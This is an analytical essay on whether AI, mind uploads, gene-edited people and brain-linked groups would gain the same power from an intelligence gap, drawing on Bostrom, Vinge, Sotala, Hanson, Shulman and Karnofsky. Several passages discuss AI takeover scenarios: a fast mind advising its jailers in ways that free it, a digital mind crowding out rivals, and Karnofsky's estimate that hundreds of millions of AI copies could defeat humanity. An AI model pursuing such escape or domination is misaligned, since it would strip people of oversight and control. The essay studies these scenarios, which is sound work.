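# Whether AI, mind uploads, gene-edited humans and brain-linked groups would gain the same power from an intelligence gap

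## The four routes and what "the same effects" means

An intelligence gap is a large difference in problem-solving ability between one mind or group and the rest of the population. Writers on the future of technology have proposed four main routes to such a gap: artificial intelligence, human brains copied into software, genetic changes to future children, and groups of people whose brains connect directly to one another. They disagree about how much the route matters. Route-independence is the claim that a mind or group far more capable than everyone else would have the same power over them, whatever it is made of and however it gained its advantage.

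The usual support for the claim is a comparison between species. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom traces the human position on the planet to "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" after our ancestors split from the other great apes. He observes that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans and gorillas have much the same kind of neurons, so the material their brains are made of does not seem to explain the difference in power. But this is a single case, and Bostrom's account of the human rise also includes upright posture, opposable thumbs, farming and a growing population, so we can't isolate the effect of the brain changes.

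### How each route would work

Engineers build artificial intelligence without starting from a particular brain. They write a program or, as is now usual, train a large neural network on data, until it can do intellectual work that people do. Writing for The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom described programs that borrow a few principles from the brain, programs that mathematicians would derive from first principles, and a brute-force approach in which a builder with enough hardware uses artificial evolution to search for something that works. He hoped for the mathematical kind because its builders would have to understand what they were doing. The networks that companies sell in 2026 draw more on loose inspiration from the brain and on sheer computing power. The result need not think like a person. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), a blogger's selection from the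 book, includes a passage in which Bostrom pictures a space of all possible minds and describes the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill as virtual clones within it.

An emulation, or upload, is a software copy of a particular human brain. Bostrom outlined the procedure for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the connections between neurons. Programmers would then combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large enough computer. In his view, this would take sophisticated technology but no new theory, because the programmers would need to know what the brain's parts do, not how they produce thought. The physicist Richard Jones disagrees. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group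 3*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, he argues that a working copy would have to include molecular detail, which would make the project infeasible. A perfect copy would keep the original's beliefs, desires and personality, but Bostrom expected cruder methods to arrive first and to yield "a distorted human-ish mind". He expected the research to contribute to brain-inspired AI even before that.

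Genetic methods work on people who do not exist yet. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person and their descendants carry the change. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos and computes a polygenic score for each (a prediction of a trait that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants), and the parents choose among them without altering the DNA. Bostrom's book also has stronger versions. *SRG 4*, from the same series of notes, singles out iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of selection into one human generation, and "spell-checking", which removes mutations that are ubiquitous in present-day genomes. All of these methods produce a child who has a human body and still has to grow up.

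In a linked group, brain-computer interfaces join the thinking of several people, more or less closely. These devices read signals from a brain, or write signals to it, and connect it to a machine or another brain. People who only talk and write already pass information between brains, slowly, so an ordinary company or government is the limiting case of a linked group, with no implants. *Superintelligence 5*, also from the reading group, points out that organisations are slow compared with their own members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but any thinking the retailer does as an organisation went into its procedures months or years earlier. A faster link might remove this delay, or it might just move the bottleneck into each brain. Bostrom doubted that one brain could "download" from another, because every brain represents concepts in its own way,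 with no standard format.

### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

Much of the debate comes from a few sentences by I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it, in a passage Bostrom quotes in full, as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good (1962) had earlier proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence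 of a small lizard, moving on to that of a human baby at many times the expense, and reaching that of the baby Newton for a small further percentage. People would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it for a better design.

Good wrote about machines, but the logic of his argument also works for people. A reader in the discussion under *SRG 4* replaced "machine" with "person" throughout: an ultraintelligent person surpasses everyone at everything, including improving people, and so produces still better people. Other readers thought this version held up about as well as the original. One of them objected that a person far above the mathematician John von Neumann in general intelligence would still lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. Another pointed out that a wasp that is a genius by wasp standards still cannot build a simple computer, let alone a greater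 mind. Good's argument does not address whether a gene-edited geneticist could improve people nearly as quickly as a program could improve programs, which depends on how long laboratory work takes and how long children take to grow up.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence: superhuman computers, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the network and interface projects intelligence amplification, and thought this was very likely an easier route than AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He reckoned that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably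 already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) still list AI, networks and amplification as possible paths.

Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be the safer route, but he admits that his survey of it did not support this. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and Vinge guesses that a creature designed from nothing might be more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". His guess goes against the common assumption that a route through human beings must be gentler.

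In 2014, Bostrom listed five possible paths to superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest": AI, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The four routes above combine the last two. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a diagram of the book with commentary, he thinks AI and emulation can lead to full superintelligence, biological enhancement may reach a weak form on its own, and interfaces are unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Networks and organisations already improve gradually, and he considers the internet a contender. Progress on the biological and organisational paths would also contribute to work on AI and emulation.

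He argues mostly that interfaces would add too little. Implants bring risks of infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, which a healthy person would accept only for a very large benefit. The retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and more data does little good unless the rest of the brain can keep up. Upgrading the rest as well would amount to building an AI inside a skull. One reader of *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* found this verdict surprising. The reader expected a hybrid to combine the best of brain and machine at any given date, as a competent chess player with a laptop could beat both the best humans and far more powerful computers. The chess evidence was already turning against hybrids in 2014. A comment under *Superintelligence 7*, a post by KatjaGrace (2014), reports a contest in which a grandmaster working with an older program lost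 3.5 to 0.5 to the best program of the day. The older program was a good deal weaker, so the result does not settle whether the human helped, but it suggests that any help was worth less than a few years of progress in software.

Bostrom also sorts superintelligence by form. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Vinge, without using the term, gives the example of a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds and does best at work that can be divided into parallel parts. A vastly larger or far better organised company or academic field would be an example. A quality superintelligence can do things that humans in practice cannot do at any speed, just as humans can do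 things that dogs cannot. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of high-speed dog thought would add up to one human insight. The forms do not match the four routes one to one. Emulations would begin with speed and, because software is easy to copy, with large numbers. A linked group is collective from the start, gene-edited people would think better but at ordinary human speed, and AI could take any of the forms. Bostrom holds that each form could in time produce the others.

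### Which effects to compare

The effects at issue are faster discovery, economic displacement, political or military dominance, and everyone else losing their say. They need to be considered separately because one can occur without the others. For example, a research institute can discover things faster than its rivals without gaining political or military dominance.

Vinge expected a jump in discovery like the one from natural selection, which tests its inventions on live animals over generations, to human beings, who can run the test in their heads. To suggest the possible scale, Bostrom cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years under industry. One more step of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom says he puts little weight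 on the pattern, which is wise because it contains only two steps. Vinge treats economic displacement as a symptom that superhuman intelligence is approaching, as automation takes over higher and higher-level jobs and leaves the truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite.

Bostrom calls the most extreme form of dominance a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that what counts as one depends on circumstances. A technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the holder might also have to be safe from attack.

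Bostrom was mainly concerned with machines, but the cases that readers of KatjaGrace's post debated all involve people. One reader proposed the Spanish conquests in America, where Cortés and then Pizarro overthrew large empires with a few hundred men each. Others answered that the Spaniards had hostages, luck with diseases such as smallpox, and many local rebels on their side. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would find allies too, perhaps as adviser to one side in a human war. Another proposed case was the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb. A reader objected that the Soviet Union had survived losing a great deal of territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. These are commenters' arguments, not historical research. In both cases, the stronger side owed its position to factors such as weapons, disease and politics rather than greater intelligence.

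People can lose their say in the decisions that shape their lives without being conquered. In the best future Vinge could imagine, those who stayed unaltered would be treated benignly and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". They would live comfortably but still have no say in those decisions.

### Three readings of the claim

People who assert or deny route-independence may mean different things by it. This report uses the three labels below to make the comparison easier, and they do not come from Good, Vinge or Bostrom.

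*At equal size*, the claim is a thought experiment in which the gap stays fixed, only the route changes, and the effects on power stay the same. It is hard to say what counts as an equal gap. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times faster, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit faster than one, and nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. One could measure the gap by the problems that a mind or group can solve in a given time. Speed and copies are then part of the gap, which makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. If one compares single minds and leaves the copies out, the claim is much bolder, but it is easy to object that one of the two minds could make a million duplicates of itself.

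*In practice*, the claim is an empirical one about the routes as they would actually arrive, each with its own likely gap size, pace and owners. Someone can consistently accept the claim for gaps of equal size but reject it in practice, for instance because they expect embryo selection never to produce as large a gap as AI could.

*In the end*, the claim is that all the routes lead to the same place, whatever happens on the way. Bostrom comes close to this on capability. He thought most of his paths probably lead to machine superintelligence ultimately, and he wrote in The Conversation that the limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of any biological cortex. Enhanced humans would do better computer science and so hasten the day when machines overtook them. Yet the same article calls enhancement perhaps the most attractive path, because more competent people would then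 oversee the transition. And *Superintelligence*, as *SRG 4* summarises it, allows that the choice of route might matter a lot even if the capabilities come out similar. Bostrom's argument therefore supports "the same end state" if that means the same machines, but not if it means the same people in charge and the same values in force.

There are four competing views on these claims. Some people think only the size of the gap matters, not how it arose. Others separate AI and emulations from the biological routes, because whoever runs a mind as software can copy it, speed it up and edit it. A third group separates AI from the other three routes, since an uploaded or edited person would begin with human motives and ties. A fourth group doubts the assumption behind the comparison. They think intelligence alone brings limited power, because power also requires resources, other people's cooperation,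 and experiments that take time however intelligent the experimenter is.

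## The view that only the size of the gap matters

People who hold this view think that how a group became more intelligent doesn't affect the power it gains. To support this, they have to draw on writers who were mostly arguing for something else. Vinge (1993) came close to the view when he named the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the precise cause of the coming change, before listing ways science might achieve it.

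### Intelligence defined without a material

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted one scale on which to compare humans, dogs, flies, robots and chat programs. They therefore ruled out any definition tied to particular senses or goals, or to particular hardware "such as silicon or biological neurons". Many of the definitions they gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) already referred to goals and environments. They settled on this one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, it reads:

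$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that give a limited total reward. V is the agent's expected reward in μ. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20. The formula doesn't include what the agent is made of or how it came to exist.

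This defines "size of the gap" in a way that applies to every route, which the view needs before anything else. IQ could not provide such a definition because an IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people. Legg and Hutter point out that some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the population of machines changes with every advance in technology.

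But nobody can use this scale to work out whether an emulation running at a hundred times human speed and a group of a thousand linked people have the same score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The top score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses the definition, alongside a later one by Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang's definition takes account of scarcity, which Legg and Hutter's formula ignores. Under their formula, an agent gets the same score however many resources it uses to think, and whether it took an afternoon to copy or twenty years to raise.

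The view is about power, but even a usable scale would measure only intelligence. Two agents could earn the same total by doing well in different environments, one through chemistry and the other through persuasion, and then fare very differently in the world they share. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adopts the definition but separates intelligence from "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. Optimization power also depends on allies, resources and the ability to obtain more of them. A defender of the view could measure the gap in optimization power instead, but then equal gaps would bring equal power by definition, whichever route produced them.

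The better reply is that intelligence produces allies and resources. Bostrom argued along these lines in 2009, in his answer to the Edge website's annual question about what would change everything. He credited human dominance to our brains, which he said are responsible for complex social organisation as well as technical and economic progress. He counted social intuition, creativity and wisdom as parts of intelligence, and suggested that brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, a sufficiently intelligent newcomer without allies or resources would soon gain both.

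The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that much larger increases in brain size came before humans and brought no comparable gain in power. A supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. If so, the size of a gap is a poor guide to its effects, even among minds made of neurons.

### The power to do harm

There is one kind of power for which the route does seem to matter little. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making ordinary people cleverer is already dangerous. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument as five claims, which run roughly as follows:

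1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
3. In a population as large as ours, a few people are bound to want to.
4. No method available now or soon could improve human morality enough to prevent this.
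5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse until such a method exists.

This argument applies however people become cleverer. The two philosophers include drugs, implants and genetic changes, and they count schooling and organised science as enhancement too. In *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, the journalist Ronald Bailey quotes their warning that one "satanic character" may soon be able to eradicate all life even if people use only traditional means such as schooling and science.

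Harris disputes the first claim. Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in a couple of minutes, and said that one can almost never save 32 lives in that time. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu reply that such chances are very rare, while any driver in a city could plough into a crowd on any day. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card. The most extreme harm, which they call Ultimate Harm, is an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. No one can do an equal good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever. I find no good answer to this in Harris's examples, because a killer,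 unlike a rescuer, doesn't need anyone to be in danger already.

Bailey disputes the link between cleverness and danger. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and the number of international conflicts fell from about six a year in the 1950s to less than one a year after 2000. England's murder rate dropped from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300 to 0.6. These figures are evidence against the idea that cleverer populations are more violent. But Persson and Savulescu's argument doesn't depend on that idea. They are worried about a handful of people with better weapons, and a falling average is weak evidence about what those few will do.

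Critics have also read the argument as a case for holding back cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, object that this would delay moral enhancement too. Persson and Savulescu deny that they want a halt, because they expect that finding ways to improve morality will require faster science.

The argument supports only part of the view that the size of the gap is all that matters. It does suggest that very different enhancements could lead to the same destructive power. But the danger comes from raising the abilities of a whole population that includes a few malicious people, so it doesn't require a gap between one group and the rest. And if removing one critical part is enough to bring down a society, extra intelligence beyond that point adds little, so the size of the gap stops mattering, as does the route to it. The power to destroy a society also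 doesn't bring the power to run it.

### Direct and indirect reach

The strongest argument for the view comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A mind's direct reach is what it can do with the abilities it already has. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do by first building other tools or minds. Set out in steps, with the additions that a defender of route-independence needs, the argument runs:

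1. A speed, collective or quality superintelligence could, given time, develop the technology to create either of the other two forms.
2. Whatever a mind could do through its creations is part of its indirect reach.
3. So all three forms have the same indirect reach.
4. Each of the four routes leads to at least one of these forms.
5. A mind's power over everyone else depends on its indirect reach.
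6. So the route makes no difference to power.

Bostrom argues only as far as step 3. His 2009 answer to Edge helps explain why he finds step 1 plausible. He expects a superintelligence to quickly develop human enhancement and uploading, among other technologies, and both are routes to further intelligence. Step 4 conflicts with his doubts about brain interfaces. A defender could weaken that step to the claim that linked or edited scientists need only be good enough to build an AI.

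Step 5 is harder to defend. Bostrom accepts that present-day humans have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, assuming we can eventually build one. If indirect reach alone determined power, a superintelligence would have no more power than we have today. He answers that any superintelligence could create the other forms much sooner than we could create our first. That is sensible, but it makes power depend on how long the building takes, which may well differ between routes.

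Direct reach gives the view less support. Bostrom doubts that the three forms can be definitively ranked by it. Speed is more useful than numbers for long chains of steps that must be taken in sequence, and quality might solve problems that neither speed nor numbers can. He asks whether an office building full of hack writers could have produced Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. Quality may in principle be only a matter of speed, since a person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program. But a person who needed a million years to finish the steps would have no practical use for the result.

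In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. The collective has to split up the task and spend effort on communication, and none of its members can work as fast as the fast mind. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, shows how much the splitting can cost. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *n* workers finish it faster than one worker by this factor:

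$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If 90 per cent of a job can be divided up, a thousand workers still need about a tenth of the time that one worker would. A single mind running a thousand times faster would need only a thousandth of the time, provided it never had to wait for the outside world. Sotala adds that extra processors can still be useful, because they can handle a larger problem in the same time.

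Grace offers a counterexample to her own claim. Groups often include people with different knowledge and approaches, so they can think more productively than one person. She answers that a single fast system could also take varied approaches, one after another. This answer works well for knowledge from books, because a mind running at a thousand times human speed could fit thirty years of study into eleven days. It works less well for knowledge that people gain by living in different places, growing crops or waiting for experiments to finish, because thinking faster does not shorten the time these take.

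There is little evidence on how a group's output grows with its size. Under the same post, the commenter Phil Goetz reports an unpublished count, based on four lists of significant advances, in which output per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists rose by about as much. He attributes the fall to limited attention, since researchers can read only so many papers. Others reply that earlier scientists had already solved the easy problems. Limited attention would hold back a large group more than a single fast mind, but a lack of easy problems would slow both.

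If Grace is right, a tenfold gain in speed would be worth at least as much as a tenfold gain in numbers, and sometimes more. That would count against the view that only the size of the gap matters, because the two gains are the same size.

### Ten years against two

Two groups can have the same indirect reach even if one needs much longer to use it. Suppose a hundred scientists with linked brains, far better at research than any ordinary institute, need ten years to build a digital mind that thinks a hundred times faster than a person. A rival company with an advanced AI needs two years to build the same thing, and both start today. Their indirect reach is the same because each can eventually build the fast mind.

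The company gets its fast mind in year two. By year ten, when the scientists are due to finish, that mind has done 800 years' worth of thinking. The company may by then have hired away half the scientists, bought up the chips they need or persuaded a government to close their laboratory. In that case the scientists never finish, even though they started with the same indirect reach as the company.

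If the company leaves the scientists alone, the outcome depends on what happens to its lead. If there is a ceiling on what any mind can do and both sides get close to it, their abilities might be equal by year thirty, although the company might own most of the data centres by then. If the fast mind keeps improving itself and the lead keeps growing, the scientists may never catch up.

The starting dates matter as much as the building times. If the scientists start nine years before the company, they finish in year ten, a year ahead of it. A group taking a slow route can therefore win, but only if it starts early enough or has no faster rival.

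They also need the means. Scientists who know exactly how to build an emulation still need microscopes, computers and electricity, and anyone who controls the supply can stop them. They also need to control what they build. Step 2 counts a creation's abilities as part of its creator's reach, which makes sense for a tool or a loyal assistant, but a new mind that pursues its own aims is a rival to its makers. Bostrom warned in 2009 that humanity's future might depend on the goals built into the first self-improving AI, so he did not assume that its makers would get what they wanted.

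The argument from reach therefore best supports eventual route-independence, and only as a claim about capability. A superintelligent group that survives, keeps its resources and wants to build the other forms can probably acquire their abilities, whichever route produced it. Route-independence remains unproved for gaps of equal size, because minds with the same indirect reach can differ in what they can do today. It also remains unproved in practice, where a defender would have to show that users of all four routes could build the next form of mind at about the same time, or that the first to do so could not shut out the rest.

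## The view that minds run as software are a separate case

In the race between the company and the linked scientists, the company pulled ahead because its new mind could do a hundred years of thinking in one year. No one knows how to speed up a brain made of cells that much. The second view starts from this difference. Whoever runs a mind as software can speed it up, copy it and test changes on the copies, whether engineers built the mind from scratch or scanned it from someone's brain. People who hold this view therefore treat AI and emulations as a separate case from edited people and linked groups.

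Sotala's 2012 survey gives the most detailed list of the advantages of "digital minds", meaning both AI and uploads, over people. It sorts these advantages into better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and freedom from human failings such as bias.

### What a mind gains from running on a computer

Serial speed is how fast a mind completes steps that must happen one after another. Even a mind that runs 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains the equivalent of more than an extra month each year, and Sotala expects it to beat any rival with the same skills and resources.

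When he wrote, though, computers were gaining more from extra processors than from faster ones, and extra processors help only with work that can run in parallel. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that cannot be divided limits the gain. If 90 per cent of the job can run in parallel, even a million processors finish it less than 10 times as fast as one. Sotala suggests that a mind could instead use the spare capacity to follow more trains of thought at once or take more into account in a decision.

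Researchers have begun to test Amdahl's law on teams of AI programs. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave twenty small programming jobs to teams of one to five copies of the same language model. The versions ranged from one in which eighteen of the jobs were independent to one in which sixteen depended on each other. The researchers assigned the jobs in advance, so the copies did not have to negotiate the division of work. The teams gained most on the divisible work and almost nothing on the serial work. Amdahl's law limits five copies to about 3.6 times the speed of one when 90 per cent of the work is parallel. Overall, the teams fell short of the law's limit even on the divisible work, although teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 copies did not fall significantly short.

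Working together can also make the results worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents that had the same total computing power. The best teams did 80.8 per cent better on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39 and 70 per cent. Since the teams had no extra computing power, these figures show the effect of dividing up the work, not of adding hardware. Results from teams of five are weak evidence about a million copies of a human-level mind, but they do count against the idea that copies of one program work together without coordination problems.

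Copying is the advantage that people on the biological routes most obviously lack. Sotala points out that a child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, and that raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A copy of a trained digital mind can start work at once and costs only the hardware it runs on. Sotala also estimates that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked as many computers as are in the largest known hijacked networks, and each were a hundred times as powerful as a 2012 personal computer. He assumes that a mind needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, which may be enough for an efficient AI. But the estimates he cites for an upload begin at 10<sup>18</sup>, and at that rate the whole network could not run even one upload in real time.

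Copies also make it safer to experiment. An upload could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each in a different way, test them over a long period and delete any that did not improve. The changes might mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering. As evidence of how far software can improve, Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But programmers understood those algorithms, and they may not understand a scanned brain.

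The last item is the transfer of skills. If skills come in separable modules, one digital mind could master a skill and share the module with all the others, whereas each person has to learn it from scratch. Nobody knows whether skills in an emulated brain are separable in this way. A company can copy the whole trained mind instead, but then it gets one person's skills and cannot combine them with another's.

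### From one willing lawyer to wages at the cost of hardware

Hanson argues that copying alone would be enough to transform the labour market. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he assumes that people learn to scan brains before anyone builds a human-level AI, and he imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her training but not her job, spouse or possessions. She doesn't mind whether she has a double, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum. If they would more than cover it, the copy doesn't need a gift, because it can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its earnings.

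Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and she would be content for a copy to live on $30,000, including $10,000 for its hardware. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is Hanson's.) Another copy is worth making whenever lawyers earn more than $30,000, so she keeps making them until the extra lawyers push the wage down to about that level. Even if most uploads find the idea repellent, they have to match her price or leave the trade. Many of the original lawyers lose their work even though there are now more lawyers than before, and a large share of those working are copies of her.

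The wage then falls from $30,000 towards $10,000. Some other upload will accept $15,000, and lenders will look for people like that because they are the most likely to repay. Copies start with the outlook of their original, so each round of copying makes the workforce more willing to live on little. Hanson expects this selection to remove any spending that does not make the workers more productive. Carl Shulman, who builds on the argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), adds that the growing number of copies would bid up the price of computing while wages fell, until the two were equal. The same would happen in other trades, since lenders would also pay to train copies for any job whose wage covered the cost.

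Hanson allows for delays. Early uploads would lack bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, and most people learn a job from co-workers, who would at first still work at human speed. The argument also assumes there are too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep their wages high. A single family of copies that supplied all the best lawyers could limit its own numbers and keep the profit, much as a software company charges more than it costs to copy a program. Ordinary lawyers would still lose their work, but the uploads would be rich rather than poor. The argument is simpler for an AI, because its owner wouldn't need to find a volunteer or pay it a wage.

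### Copies that act as one

Hanson's lawyers compete with one another, but Shulman expects groups of copies to do better by acting together. He also expects competition to favour emulations willing to be deleted for the good of the group. He calls such a group a superorganism.

Shulman argues first that emulations could be more productive. An operator could save an emulation when it is rested, alert and interested in its work. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from the saved file and delete it when the task was done, before it got tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. Training would improve too, because teachers could try different methods on thousands of copies, use the best pupil as the template for the next generation and delete the others.

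Deletion would also prevent value drift, the gradual change in what a mind wants. Before choosing a template, the group could put copies through long psychological tests and staged situations to check their loyalties. It would then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience could change its values, which human rulers have never been able to do with their officials. Shulman suggests that billions of these copies could staff a uniform army, police force and bureaucracy, with a separate official watching each of the other residents if the rulers wanted that.

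A superorganism might also fight wars that others would not. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, while for a superorganism the losses would be no worse than the deletions of an ordinary working day, provided it could build new hardware afterwards. The same methods could also help keep the peace, because two rival states could send a joint team of copies to inspect each other's laboratories, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't take secrets home.

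Shulman's argument needs only a few suitable emulations to be willing to be deleted. If their groups are more productive, they can outbid the others for computers. On whether anyone would agree to deletion, he cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As he says, the question was about a person's successor, not about a copy that dies while its siblings carry on. In an Oxford seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

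### Numbers without greater ability

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, has argued that copies of people could become dominant even if none was cleverer than a person. His *The Duplicator* (2021) imagines a machine that instantly copies anyone who walks into it. In the models he draws on, for much of history more people had more ideas, which raised output, which supported more people. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Duplicating people would restore it, and he thinks the world economy might then double every year or even month. He admits that economists dispute how well the models fit past growth. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), he adds that whoever controls the computer that runs a digital community could program it to return to an earlier state whenever the wrong person came to power, keeping a government in place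 indefinitely.

A year later, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky estimated how many copies the maker of the first human-level AI could run. He assumes that training the AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and running it takes 10<sup>14</sup> a second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, recruit human allies and design weapons. He thinks they could defeat humanity if they all worked against it.

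Both of his inputs are guesses. If the AI cost ten times as much to run, there would still be about 30 million copies, more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. His assumption that all the copies would work together matters more, and he makes it for the sake of argument. If rival companies owned the 300 million copies, and the copies served their owners, they would mostly compete with one another.

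### Quarrels, tangled brains and scarce chips

The legal scholar John Danaher reviewed Sotala's survey in 2013 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He thought it made a "reasonably powerful case" that future AIs would have decisive advantages over people, but called the links from those advantages to an intelligence explosion or human doom "a little sketchy". Someone still has to show that the advantages are of the right kind, since being easy to copy, for example, does not by itself enable a mind to design a better one.

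Danaher also wondered whether perfect co-operation would be as easy as it sounds, since some self-interest might be useful to any clever machine and even ants in a colony do not co-operate perfectly. Hanson had raised the same doubt about uploads in 1994, when he wrote that some families of copies might be very loyal while others "might fight constantly". He thought a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different. Copies may also resent the terms of their employment. *Imagining yourself as a digital person*, another post on Karnofsky's blog, discusses the worry that a temporary copy is treated unfairly. Karnofsky suggests that the copy could retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to keep the cost low.

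In his reply to Shulman, a blog post called *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson observes that families, teams and firms often share values but nations do so much less, and he sees no reason why copying should remove this difficulty at large scales. If a group gives its copies different jobs, they adapt to those jobs, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned back into one mind. If it keeps restoring them all from a single template, they stay loyal but learn little, and the group innovates less. Hanson also thinks property and contracts could achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. For example, an emulation could agree before it is copied that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for its computer.

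This is a good answer to the idea of one superorganism that runs the world, but it gives much less support to the view that edited people would be just as powerful as emulations. Hanson still expects large groups of workers copied from one highly trained emulation, and he agrees that they would co-operate somewhat more easily. His contracts also depend on copying, since nobody can agree on the terms of a child's life with the child before it is born.

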